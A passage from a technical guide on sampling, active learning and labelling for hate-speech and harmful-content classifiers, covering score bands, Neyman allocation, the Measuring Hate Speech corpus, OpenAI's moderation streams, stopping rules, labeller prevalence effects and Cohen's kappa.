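Bands aren't essential, since a system like Pinterest's can let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score.

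### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) sampled from every score band to build one of the best-documented hate-speech datasets. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, they scored 54 million comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and chose about 50,000 for labelling. They collected the comments between March and August 2019 and kept those mainly in English and between 4 and 600 characters long.

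They wanted to measure hatefulness on a scale, so they needed comments that weren't hateful as well as ones that were. Their scale has eight levels, running from support for genocide through violence, dehumanisation, hostility and bias to neutral remarks, supportive comments and counterspeech (replies that oppose hate). They aimed for an equal number of comments at each level, or 12.5% each, which a random sample would not have come close to providing.

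The team scored each comment twice, estimating how likely it was to mention an identity group, such as a religion or nationality, and how hateful it was. A single score for hostility would have filled much of the top band with comments that aren't hate speech, such as furious ones about a football referee. The team trained both scoring models on 4,000 comments that people had labelled in a pilot study. Both models used a ready-made Google system, Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn each comment into a list of numbers.

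The two scores together gave five bands:

| Band | Identity relevance | Predicted hatefulness | What the team expected to find | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Any | Comments about no identity group | Under |
| 2 | High | Low | Supportive comments and counterspeech | Heavily over |
| 3 | High | Moderate | Neutral comments | Under |
| 4 | High | High | Mild or moderate hate speech | Heavily over |
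| 5 | High | Very high | Violent hate speech | Heavily over |

Band 2 is the unusual choice because a builder looking only for hate would have little reason to label friendly comments about Muslims or gay people. However, a classifier that has rarely seen such comments may treat the names of the groups as a sign of hate. In the Nigerian project, Tonneau and colleagues guarded against the same mistake by adding, for each community, 50 random tweets that mentioned it.

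Kennedy and colleagues also set platform quotas of 40% from Reddit, 40% from Twitter and 20% from YouTube. A comment's chance of selection therefore depends on both its platform and its band, and each of the fifteen combinations has its own sampling weight. Each labeller received a batch that mixed comments across the bands.

Every comment in the scored corpus had some chance of selection, including those in band 1. The team avoided filtering by slurs or hashtags because a classifier can learn those shortcuts instead of learning to recognize hate. They compare the design to a case-control study, in which medical researchers deliberately recruit many people who have a disease, and note that weighting can restore the original proportions. Weighting can't correct for gaps in the corpus itself, which excludes comments of more than 600 characters and takes its YouTube comments from videos posted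 near large American cities.

Anyone using such weights on the published data needs to recount the comments in each band first. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 labelled comments, but the public release, *Measuring Hate Speech*, has 39,565. If each band lost the same share of its comments, every weight should rise by about 27%; otherwise, each band needs its own correction.

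### Neyman allocation

Taking 2,500 labels from each band is a good way to find positives, but a different split is better when the main goal is to measure prevalence. In the invented corpus, the estimate would be 20,000 positives in the top band, give or take about 400, and 6,000 in the bottom band, give or take about 9,300. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring posts, so more labels would help there.

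As in the toy corpus of 100,000 posts, the cause is the large sampling weights in the bottom band. With 2,500 labels per band, each post drawn from the top band represents 16 posts, while each post drawn from the bottom band represents 14,400. The bottom band's sample also has about a one-in-three chance of containing any positives.

The best way to divide a fixed number of labels among the bands is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Suppose a band holds *N* posts, the builder labels *n* of them, and a share *p* of the band's posts are positive. The standard deviation *s* within the band measures how much its posts differ from one another and equals the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.5 when half the posts are positive and close to zero when almost none are. The band adds *N*²*s*²/*n* to the variance (the square of the typical error)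 of the estimated total.

An extra label in a band lowers the variance of the estimated total by about *N*²*s*²/*n*², where *N* is the number of posts in the band, *s* is the standard deviation within it, and *n* is the number of labels. If this reduction were larger in one band than in another, the builder could improve the estimate by moving a label from the second band to the first. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal in every band, which happens when *n* is proportional to *N* × *s*.

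| Band | Posts (*N*) | Standard deviation (*s*) | *N* × *s* | Labels out of 10,000 | Positives expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 236 | 118 |
| Next 0.9% | 360,000 | 0.3 | 108,000 | 1,276 | 128 |
| Next 9% | 3,600,000 | 0.0705 | 253,900 | 2,999 | 15 |
| Bottom 90% | 36,000,000 | 0.0129 | 464,700 | 5,489 | 0.9 |
| Total | 40,000,000 | | 846,600 | 10,000 | 262 |

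More than half the labels go to the bottom band, where about one post in 6,000 is positive. This band is 900 times the size of the top one, which calls for more labels. Its posts are nearly all alike, which calls for fewer, but its standard deviation is only about 39 times smaller. The bottom band therefore gets 23 times as many labels as the top one. Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb is to label bands with a medium share of positives. That works for their bands, which are equal in size, so only the standard deviation varies.

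The two designs suit different purposes. Neyman allocation cuts the typical error in the estimated total from about 10,800 positives to 8,500, but it finds only 262 positives, about a sixth as many as equal allocation. For training, there is some theoretical support for a more even split. Many people who train classifiers on rare events weight each positive in proportion to how rare positives are. A theorem in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows that with this weighting, the best ratio of positives to negatives no longer depends on how rare positives are, and is one to one if both classes are equally varied. But the theorem applies to examples whose class is already known, and a builder choosing posts to label has only their scores.

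A guaranteed minimum per band is a good compromise. *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (Bai, Pei and colleagues, 2024) uses Neyman allocation with a minimum number of labels per band, and caps each band's labels at the number of posts it contains. In the invented corpus, the builder could give the top band 1,000 labels and divide the other 9,000 among the remaining bands by Neyman's rule, which gives each of them more than 1,000. The expected number of positives rises from 262 to 632, and the typical error grows by only 3%.

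The gain from any of these designs depends on how well the model ranks the posts. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by estimating what share of the images belonged to one category. The true share was 10%. Compared with a random sample of the same size, Neyman allocation cut the variance of the estimate by 31% to 39% with a simple model and by up to 84% with a neural network. They also tried labelling the images the model was least sure about and using the share of positives among them as the estimate, which gave figures as high as 37.5%.

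A sample designed for one kind of harm can give poor estimates for another. For example, posts that encourage self-harm may be scattered through the low bands of a score for threats, where each sampled post would carry a very large weight. Bai and colleagues use a program to choose the cut-offs and reject any cut-off that would make the estimate for one of their chosen categories worse than the estimate from a random sample.

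### When the shares are unknown

Neyman's rule requires knowing the share of positives in each band, which is what the builder is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from every band and use it to estimate the standard deviations. They add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot, because a band with no positives in its pilot would otherwise seem to have no variation and get no further labels.

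This worked in their simulation, where 4.1% of comments were toxic, but it can go wrong when positives are much rarer. Suppose the pilot in the invented corpus takes 50 posts from each band. The 50 from the bottom band will almost certainly include no positives, so the imaginary positive would put the band's estimated share at 1 in 52, or 1.9%, when the true share is 0.017%. The lower two bands would then probably get about 98% of the labels, with nearly 8,900 going to the bottom band. The estimate would be less accurate than if the builder had taken 2,500 posts from each band.

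For the low bands, an informed guess is usually better than a small pilot. The builder can base the guess on any labels from an earlier round or from the check on rejected posts, or can assume a share of harmful posts somewhat higher than seems likely. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since the weights depend on how many posts the builder drew, not on the guess behind that number. *Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) gives a way to approach the best division by updating it as labels arrive.

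Adding more bands doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues found that it didn't when positives were rare, because each band had too few pilot labels to show how much its posts varied. The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling* (2025) give two posts per band as the minimum, since one post can't show any variation. With positives this rare, two is far too few to be useful.

Labels may also cost more in some bands than in others, for example if three people must read each high-scoring post and an expert must settle disputes. The builder can account for this by dividing each band's *N* × *s* by the square root of its cost per label. A band whose labels cost four times as much then gets half as many labels as it otherwise would.

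### Duplicates, prolific authors and languages

High-scoring bands often contain many copies of the same post, because people copy and paste abuse and automated accounts repeat it. If 5,000 of the 40,000 posts in the top band were versions of a single threat, about 310 of the band's 2,500 labels would go to that threat. Rahman and colleagues found 8,000 duplicates in roughly 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues had released.

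Exact copies are easy to find once a program has removed links, usernames and differences in capitals and spacing. To find near-duplicates, it can break each post into overlapping runs of a few words and group the posts that share most of those runs. The threshold for grouping shouldn't be too loose, because "I will find you" and "I will never find you" share most of their words but have opposite meanings.

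One copy from each group is usually enough for training. Measuring prevalence by posts requires counting every copy, since each one is a harmful post on the platform. The builder can leave the copies in for the draw, have people label one from each group, and give the same label to the others in the sample. This saves as much labelling money as removing the copies before the draw, and it leaves the inclusion probabilities unchanged.

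A few authors can dominate a dataset in the same way, as they did in Waseem and Hovy's, and a classifier trained on it may learn to recognise those authors' writing. The 9,667 tweets that Rahman and colleagues labelled came from 9,534 users, none of whom contributed more than 15. They avoided the problem without capping the number of tweets per user because they started from a random sample of all tweets. Builders who start from a keyword search or a small forum are more likely to need a cap.

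A per-author cap works best when it is applied at random before the draw, because the inclusion probabilities are then easy to work out. Suppose one author has 300 posts in the top band and the cap is 5. The program keeps 5 of the 300 at random and does the same for every other author over the cap, which leaves, say, 32,000 posts in the band, and then draws 2,500 of them. Each of this author's posts had a 5/300 chance of being kept and then a 2,500/32,000 chance of being drawn, so its weight is 768. A post by someone under the cap has a weight of 12.8. Nobody can calculate these weights if a project manager instead deletes surplus posts by hand after the draw.

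Weights as large as 768 make a prevalence estimate less stable, so a sample meant only for measurement should have a high cap or no cap.

Quotas by language also change the weights. If 36,000 of the posts in the top band are in English and 4,000 are in Tamil, a quota of 1,250 each gives the English posts a weight of 28.8 and the Tamil posts a weight of 3.2. Without a quota, only about 250 of the 2,500 labels would go to Tamil posts, which may be too few to train on. Quotas can also cover the targets of abuse. For one part of their training data, Tonneau and colleagues took at most four tweets for each pairing of a hate word with a community, so that the most common slurs didn't crowd out the rest.

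Each extra division leaves fewer labels for each group. Four score bands, three platforms and five languages make 60 groups, so 10,000 labels come to about 167 per group. Quotas usually make sense only where the builder plans to report a separate result or has good reason to expect different kinds of harm.

### Records to keep

The weights are only as good as the records behind them, and most of those are hard to reconstruct once the corpus or the model has changed. For every post it draws, the program should save:

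- the post's text as it stood at the time, because authors edit and delete posts
- the unrounded score, with the exact version of the scoring model and any prompt
- the band and its cut-offs, with the number of posts in the band and the number drawn
- the language, platform, duplicate group and author code that any quota or cap relied on
- the random number that selected the post, and its final inclusion probability

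The version of the score matters most when a project runs in several rounds. For their pilot, Kennedy and colleagues used Perspective's score for attacks on identity and a measure of similarity to a list of identity terms, then switched to their own models for the main sample. A comment in the top band of the pilot could easily fall into a different band later, so anyone who combines the two rounds needs to know which scores were used to select each comment.

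The builder should also keep a row for every post that was drawn but never labelled, and record the reason. If labellers skip the most disturbing posts in a score band, the posts they do label no longer represent that band.

Adding up the sampling weights in each band catches many mistakes. The total should equal the number of posts in the band, exactly if every post there has the same weight and approximately if caps have made the weights differ. In the equal design, 2,500 posts with a weight of 16 add up to 40,000, and the four bands together add up to 40 million. If the total is far from the number of posts, the program has probably used planned band sizes instead of counted ones, or somebody has removed posts after the draw.

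## Repeating the search as labels come in

A scoring model trained before the project starts can only find posts like those in its original training data. Active learning improves the model as labels come in. In each round, the builder trains a classifier on all the labels so far, scores the unlabelled posts, and uses the scores to choose the next batch for the labellers.

The classifier has to be cheap to run because every round scores the posts again. We estimated earlier that a BERT-sized model could score 40 million posts for $22, so 25 rounds would cost $550. The same rounds would cost $42,000 with the cheap language model.

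### Finding the first positives

The first classifier needs positive examples to train on, but nobody has found any yet. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, met this problem at a company that kept adverts away from pages with pornography, hate speech and similar content. They removed positives from a large set of labelled web pages until only one page in 10,000 was positive. With 10,000 labels, neither random sampling nor active learning reliably found a positive.

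Their solution was to pay people to search for positives, for example with a search engine. In one test, searching was worth the money as long as a positive found this way cost less than about eight times as much as an ordinary label. In the company's own work, such a positive cost about twice as much. The test only simulated the searchers, by drawing positives at random from labelled data. Real searching could do better, because people may find especially informative examples, or worse, because they and their search engine may miss some kinds of positive.

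Builders have started in other ways too. *ETHOS* (Mollas et al., 2020) began with 454 YouTube comments that volunteers on an anti-hate site had already labelled, 120 of them as hateful. Markov and colleagues used a template to have GPT-3 write self-harm examples. They randomly chose the narrator, the type of text and a word the example had to include, and told the model not to use the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier couldn't rely on it. Today a builder can also give a language model a written definition of the harmful content and have it screen a few hundred thousand posts.

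All these methods favour some kinds of harmful post over others, and the later rounds can inherit that bias.

### Certainty and uncertainty sampling

Most loops choose posts by one of two rules. Let *p*(*x*) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that post *x* is positive.

- Certainty sampling takes the posts with the highest *p*(*x*).
- Uncertainty sampling takes the posts with the smallest |*p*(*x*) − 0.5|, which are those closest to an even chance.

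If three posts score 0.97, 0.52 and 0.08, certainty sampling picks the first and uncertainty sampling the second. Neither would pick the third.

Uncertainty sampling is more common in machine learning because labels on borderline posts are more useful for setting the classifier's decision boundary. When a category is very rare, however, the classifier has been trained on too few positives to place that boundary even roughly. Rahman and colleagues therefore favour certainty sampling, which finds as many positives as possible. It also supplies near misses, since many of the posts an early classifier scores highest turn out to be harmless.

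Uncertainty sampling and certainty sampling pick the same posts as long as no unlabelled post scores above 0.5, because the posts closest to 0.5 are then also the highest-scoring ones. They diverge once the classifier gives many posts high scores. Certainty sampling then uses more and more of the labelling budget on posts that the classifier already recognises, so it makes sense to mix in other kinds of post.

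### OpenAI's three streams

The moderation system that Markov and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022 used such a mixture. It drew some prompts at random, some with scores above a threshold and some with scores near 0.5. The team merged the three streams, then used metadata (recorded facts about each prompt other than its text) to adjust the result so that each group's share was proportional to the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 prompts and another had 100, the ratio between them would fall from 100:1 to 10:1. This keeps large groups from crowding out small ones. The team also changed the balance between streams over time, depending on which categories most needed work.

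To test the system, they trained two series of models, both starting from the same 6,000 labelled examples of public data. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 prompts from OpenAI's traffic, and they added about 2,000 of them to the training set. They chose the prompts with the three streams for one series and at random for the other. The counts below assume that the published percentages cover all of the roughly 6,000 prompts added in each series.

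| Category | Random | Three streams | Ratio | Approximate positives, random and three streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 and 1,532 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 and 145 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 and 185 |
| Hate with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 and 40 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 and 595 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 and 111 |
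| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 and 385 |

The often-quoted figure of 22 times as many undesired examples comes from the hate with threats category, where the random series found about two. If the random series had found one more, the ratio would have been about 13. Every category improved at least tenfold, so the gain is real, but the exact ratios for the rarest categories are mostly noise.

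The models also improved. Markov and colleagues report up to tenfold gains in average precision for rare categories, measured on about 5,500 prompts from OpenAI's traffic. Both series had the same number of labels, so the difference comes from how the team chose them. However, a tenfold gain is easier from a very low start, and could be a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. The experiment also tested the three streams only together, so we can't tell from it whether the high-scoring prompts or the uncertain ones contributed more.

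### Twenty-five rounds on Nigerian Twitter

To build the Nigerian training set, Tonneau and colleagues first used 89 hateful words and the names of 12 communities that are often targets of hate to pick 1,607 tweets, about a third of which were hateful. They trained a classifier on these tweets, used it to rank their training pool of 100 million tweets, and labelled 100 tweets from the top 10% of the ranking. They did this 25 times, retraining the classifier after each round.

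The team calls this certainty sampling, but they also sampled tweets below the highest scores. They divided the top 10 million tweets into five bands by rank: the first 1,000, then up to 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million. In each round they drew the same number from every band, so a fifth of the labels went to tweets ranked between 1 million and 10 million, which strict certainty sampling would never have selected.

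They also changed the search over its 25 rounds. In the first ten, they searched only tweets that named one of the communities, and in the other fifteen, the whole pool. For the first twenty rounds, they ranked tweets separately for hateful and for merely offensive content and split the labels equally between the two. In the last five, they searched only for hate.

Of the 2,500 tweets, 2,405 got a majority label, and about 25% of those were hateful. The loop therefore found slightly fewer positives per label than the keywords had. The positives it did find were more varied:

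| Hateful tweets from | Without a seed keyword | Average distance between tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.5% | 0.139 |
| Active learning | 72.5% | 0.152 |
| Random sample | 93.8% | 0.172 |

The distance is measured between numerical representations of the tweets' meaning, so a larger figure means more variety. The gap in keywords exists partly because the team used keywords to choose the first set, so the comparison with the random sample is more informative. On both measures, the loop's tweets fall between the keyword tweets and the hateful tweets in the random sample, which reflect what people actually post. On distance, the loop's tweets are less than halfway from the keyword tweets to the random sample.

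Variety also produced better classifiers. Tonneau and colleagues cut the two training sets to the same size and mix of classes, then trained several models on each. The models trained on the active learning tweets had significantly higher average precision on random tweets. Models with no earlier training on African text gained the most, while one trained on billions of Nigerian tweets depended less on variety in the labelled set. The random test set had only about 50 hateful tweets, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

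### Replaying old datasets

Running the same search several times with real labellers is expensive, so most researchers simulate it. They take a labelled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the loop selects that item.

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, did this with Wikipedia comments and with tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. From each source they made three pools of 20,000 posts, in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They started with 20 posts chosen by keyword and added 50 at a time by uncertainty sampling. DistilRoBERTa, a small pre-trained language model, needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the score it got when trained on all 20,000. On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the best model from these rounds scored 0.855, compared with 0.807 for the model trained on the full pool.

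Most of that efficiency came from the pre-trained model. With random sampling on the two less abusive Wikipedia pools, the same model needed just 100 to 150 more labels. The 90% target is also easier than it sounds, because the score averages performance on abusive and harmless posts. At 5% abuse, a classifier that flags nothing scores about 0.49. A model that reaches 90% of 0.807 probably has about three-quarters of the full model's performance on abusive posts.

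Rahman and colleagues simulated this process on the 4,725 tweets they had selected by pooling. They began with five hateful and five harmless tweets and retrained a simple classifier after every label. Certainty sampling did better than uncertainty sampling throughout, especially in the first fifth of the labels. After half the set had been labelled, the loop had found about 80% of the hateful tweets, compared with the 50% expected from random order. They also report an F1 of at least 0.9 at that point, but this score counts the human labels as correct answers for the half that people had read, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new tweets.

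Both replays are seriously limited because they search datasets that were already enriched, with 5% to 50% positives in one case and 14% in the other. Keywords and earlier models had removed most of the harmless posts, along with the harmful posts that are hardest to find, so the replays can't test whether a loop would find those harmful posts. At a prevalence of 0.2%, Kirk and colleagues' pools would have held 40 positives instead of 1,000 or more.

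### Active learning and language models

Researchers have only recently begun to study loops that use language models on rare categories. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) notes that earlier work on active learning with large pre-trained models had not systematically examined unbalanced classes. One new result suggests that a loop adds little once a language model has filtered the posts.

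Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, looked for hostility to immigrants in 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts. They first used a language model, Llama 3.3, to select the 25,974 comments that mentioned immigration, and had people label 5,000 of these. They then simulated repeated rounds of annotation by revealing the labels for 30 comments at the start and 50 more in each of ten rounds. They compared four ways of choosing comments, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, and none reliably beat random sampling. Hostile comments were common in this pool, so random sampling found them easily.

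Price is also an argument against the loop. The 530 human labels it used cost $44. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments for $28, plus $6 for the filter. Classifiers trained on those labels did better on three of the four models tested, and about equally well on the fourth. When labels are this cheap, a builder can label everything that passes the filter instead of choosing which of those comments to label.

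That makes the filter's misses more important. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the discarded comments, and it found no references to immigration. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.6% of the 252,000 discarded comments could still be positive. That is about 1,500 comments, compared with the 5,651 positives that GPT-5.2 found in the pool. The check also used one language model to check another, and the team suggests having people repeat it.

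### How a loop gets stuck

Suppose the first positives are all explicit threats, such as "I will kill you". The classifier learns those words and gives a score of 0.02 to a veiled threat such as "nice house, shame if it burned". Certainty sampling skips the veiled threat because its score is low, and uncertainty sampling skips it because its score is far from 0.5. The next batch adds further explicit threats, and the retrained classifier scores veiled ones even lower.

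Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this on comments from the public Measuring Hate Speech dataset. They looked for hate against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the pool. Every positive in the starting set targeted Muslims, so the loop had to find hate against Jews, Christians and others without any starting examples. After ten rounds of 100 labels, they tested how much of the hate against each group the classifier caught, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

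| How the loop chose comments | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| Random sampling | 49% | 17% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

The biased start only partly explains the 2% recall. Uncertainty sampling did almost as badly when the first positives covered every religion, with a recall of 5%, so it was a poor choice for this task. The random row shows the inherited bias more clearly, since that classifier caught hate against Muslims almost three times as often as the rest. Silcock and Löwe didn't test certainty sampling, but it relies on the same scores and could easily get stuck in the same way.

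Discriminative active learning selects the posts least like those already labelled, regardless of how harmful they look. The builder trains a second classifier to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, then labels the posts it most confidently places in the unlabelled group. Of the 101 positives this method found, 94 targeted religions missing from the starting set.

Discriminative active learning also has drawbacks. In a parallel test on news articles, where the missing topic was easy to recognise, almost every method found the topic, but discriminative active learning collected only 83 positives, against 219 for uncertainty sampling. On the hate speech task, fewer than one in five of the comments that any of the classifiers flagged were positive. Positives were rare in this pool, but the test was another replay of a selected dataset. The method looks most useful as one of several ways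 to choose items for annotation.

Adding purely random posts helps little when positives are rare. If a builder adds 200 random posts to each of 25 rounds, and 0.2% of posts are positive, the random posts will include about ten positives in all. If a fifth of harmful posts are veiled threats, about two of those ten will be veiled threats. Drawing from the middle ranks, as Tonneau and colleagues did, finds more veiled threats for the same money, provided the classifier ranks them above most harmless posts. New keywords and user reports can also bring in positives that the classifier would miss.

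Letting a classifier expand its own training set is even riskier. The site that supplied the first comments for *ETHOS* had done this, and Mollas and colleagues found the larger dataset more repetitive than the original, so they went back to the first 454 comments. As they collected new ones, they counted the comments for each type of hate and aimed later searches at types that still had too few.

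### Deciding when to stop

A plateau in accuracy or a fall in positives per batch does not reliably show that a loop has finished. In one of Attenberg and Provost's tests, which looked for science posts in old discussion groups, uncertainty sampling improved the classifier quickly and then stalled. Whole groups of positives were still among the posts that the classifier confidently rated negative. The loop reached them only after it had used up the less certain posts, and accuracy then rose again, so stopping at the plateau would have missed them. Positives per batch may also fall because the loop has exhausted the kinds of positive that the classifier can detect, while other kinds remain.

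Lawyers and medical researchers also have to decide when to stop searching large collections of documents. Most of their stopping rules aim for a target recall, such as 95% of the relevant documents. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) traces this aim to lawsuits, where one side may have to hand over relevant documents and show that it found enough of them. Examining more documents gives better evidence that the search has reached its target, but the reason for stopping is to save that work (*A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, 2025). The methods in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) instead stop the search when the reviewers have what they need to answer their question, and get comparable results from far fewer documents.

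Target recall suits a builder with a small, closed collection. Suppose a forum has 50,000 posts, and the loop has found 300 positives among the 5,000 labelled so far. The builder has people label a random 1,500 of the other 45,000. If none is positive, the rate among the unlabelled posts is at most about 0.2%, or 90 posts. The loop has then found at least 77% of the positives (300 of 390). If two are positive, the best estimate is 60 remaining positives and a recall of 83%, but recall could be as low as 61%.

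In a corpus of 40 million posts with 80,000 positives, nobody needs to find them all. A training set needs enough positives of every important kind, so the random check should look for unfamiliar kinds:

1. Draw posts at random from ranks that the loop has rarely sampled. In the invented corpus, 2,000 posts from the band between the top 1% and the top 10% would contain about ten positives.
2. Have someone compare each positive with those already in the training set and mark any new target, wording or type of threat.
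3. If there are new kinds, add them to the training set and continue. If there are none, the check gives some support for stopping.

Ten familiar positives are weak evidence, since up to about 26% of the positives in that band could still be of an unfamiliar kind. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 positives, or 12,000 labels at this rate, which may be practical only if a language model does the labelling. A test that needs less labelling is to leave one known kind of harm out of the starting set and see whether the loop finds it. If it doesn't, the loop has probably also missed kinds that nobody thought of.

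The builder should decide in advance when to run these checks. In the forum example, a check of 1,500 posts has a 5% chance of finding no positives even if 0.2% of the remaining posts are positive. If the builder draws a new check after each of ten rounds and stops at the first clean one, the chance of being misled rises to as much as 40%. Using small checks to guide the search and saving one large, fresh sample for the final decision is safer.

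## How a high share of harmful posts affects the labels

In the invented corpus of 40 million posts, drawing 2,500 from each of the four bands gives labellers an enriched queue in which about 15% of posts are harmful, compared with about 0.2% in a random slice. If labellers judge a borderline post partly by comparing it with the posts around it, they could label the same insult harmless in the enriched queue and harmful in the random slice.

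### How rarity moves the boundary

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people keep a category steady as examples of it become rarer. In the first of seven experiments, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots in shades from purple to blue and said whether each one was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, while for the other that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. Later experiments found the same effect even when people knew that blue dots would become rarer, or could win $10 for answering consistently.

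An enriched queue is closer to the fifth experiment, in which the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% and people called fewer of the in-between dots blue. If labellers behave the same way, they will count fewer borderline posts as threats when the queue contains many threats. In active learning, their threshold could also shift between rounds as the share of positives in each batch changes.

The seventh experiment comes closest to labelling posts. In it, 84 students approved or rejected research proposals of 5 to 37 words. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, used the same design to have 138 students judge whether behaviours in 240 one-sentence descriptions were part of a mental illness. The students' concept of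 mental illness also widened, but the effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers calculated that their study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

### Missed targets and feedback

Research on visual search suggests the opposite. In a simulated baggage check from 2007, people searching X-rays for guns and knives missed a considerably larger share of them when weapons appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in 50%. At 2%, people were less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon.

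In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the contradiction to feedback. They analysed 51 people who each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue was rare, people called more ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. The team suggests that people without feedback notice how seldom they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

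Strictness could also persist after the feedback ended. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who did the half with feedback first showed no widening afterwards.

Many labelling projects mix test questions into the queue and correct labellers as soon as they get one wrong. When few posts in the queue are harmful, most of those corrections could be for false alarms, which might teach labellers to mark harmful posts as harmless. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts in the test questions should reduce that risk, but this is a guess based on experiments with dots and shapes.

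### Order effects in annotation

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found in three crowdsourced datasets that the previous item affected the next label, sometimes making annotators more likely to repeat a label and sometimes less. Annotators may switch labels because of the gambler's fallacy, since a harmless post can seem overdue after four harmful ones in a row. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) also found that judgements changed with the order in which annotators saw the items. Their paper continues research that began with tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language.

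If every labeller reads the posts in the same order, a majority vote won't remove these effects, because the same neighbouring posts influence all the votes. Shuffling the order separately for each labeller takes no extra work and turns a shared bias into noise that partly averages out.

There is direct evidence for order effects, but the evidence for prevalence effects comes mostly from students judging dots, faces and short texts without a detailed rulebook. Clear written rules may well weaken prevalence effects. None of these experiments measured how much labels change when the harmful share of a queue rises from 0.2% to 15%, so a builder who needs to know would have to measure it.

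A simple test is to pick posts near the boundary between harmful and harmless and randomly assign labellers to see them in either a mostly harmful or a mostly harmless batch. Detecting a change from 45% to 55% in the share of these posts labelled harmful takes about 400 labels in each group, and more if they come from only a few people.

### Harder posts in the top bands

Labellers also disagree more in the high-scoring bands because the posts there are harder to judge. A post gets a high score by resembling harmful ones, so the top bands include jokes between friends, quoted abuse, reclaimed slurs and angry political posts. Almost everything in the bottom band is plainly harmless. If labellers disagree on 20% of posts in the top band and 0.5% in the bottom one, a project manager might wrongly conclude that the labellers working on the top band are careless.

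Even annotators who read a post carefully can also disagree about it because they hold different views. In the two online studies in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), anti-Black posts tended to get lower toxicity ratings from conservative annotators than from others, and the same was true of annotators whose survey answers showed more racist beliefs.

The time labellers spend on each post can help show whether they disagree because the post is difficult or because they are careless. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that three language models reasoned for longer on the judgements that took people longer, which suggests that some cases are hard for both. Labellers who disagree with colleagues are probably taking the work seriously if they slow down on those cases, and probably not if they answer everything in two seconds.

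### Kappa and rare positives

Projects usually summarise disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

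Suppose two labellers read 1,000 posts from an enriched sample, and each calls half of them harmful.

| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 475 | 25 |
| First labeller: harmless | 25 | 475 |

The labellers agree on 95% of posts. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. The next table also has 50 disagreements, but each labeller calls only 3% of the posts harmful.

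| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 5 | 25 |
| First labeller: harmless | 25 | 945 |

Raw agreement is still 95%, but the labellers would now agree on 94.2% of posts by chance, so kappa falls to 0.14. If each labeller called 10% of the posts harmful, kappa would be 0.72 with the same raw agreement.

The low kappa in the second table reflects a real problem, though people often dismiss low kappas on rare categories as a quirk of the formula. When one labeller calls a post harmful, the other agrees in only 5 of 30 cases, compared with 475 of 500 in the first table. This share, called positive agreement, is easier to interpret than kappa and worth reporting beside it.

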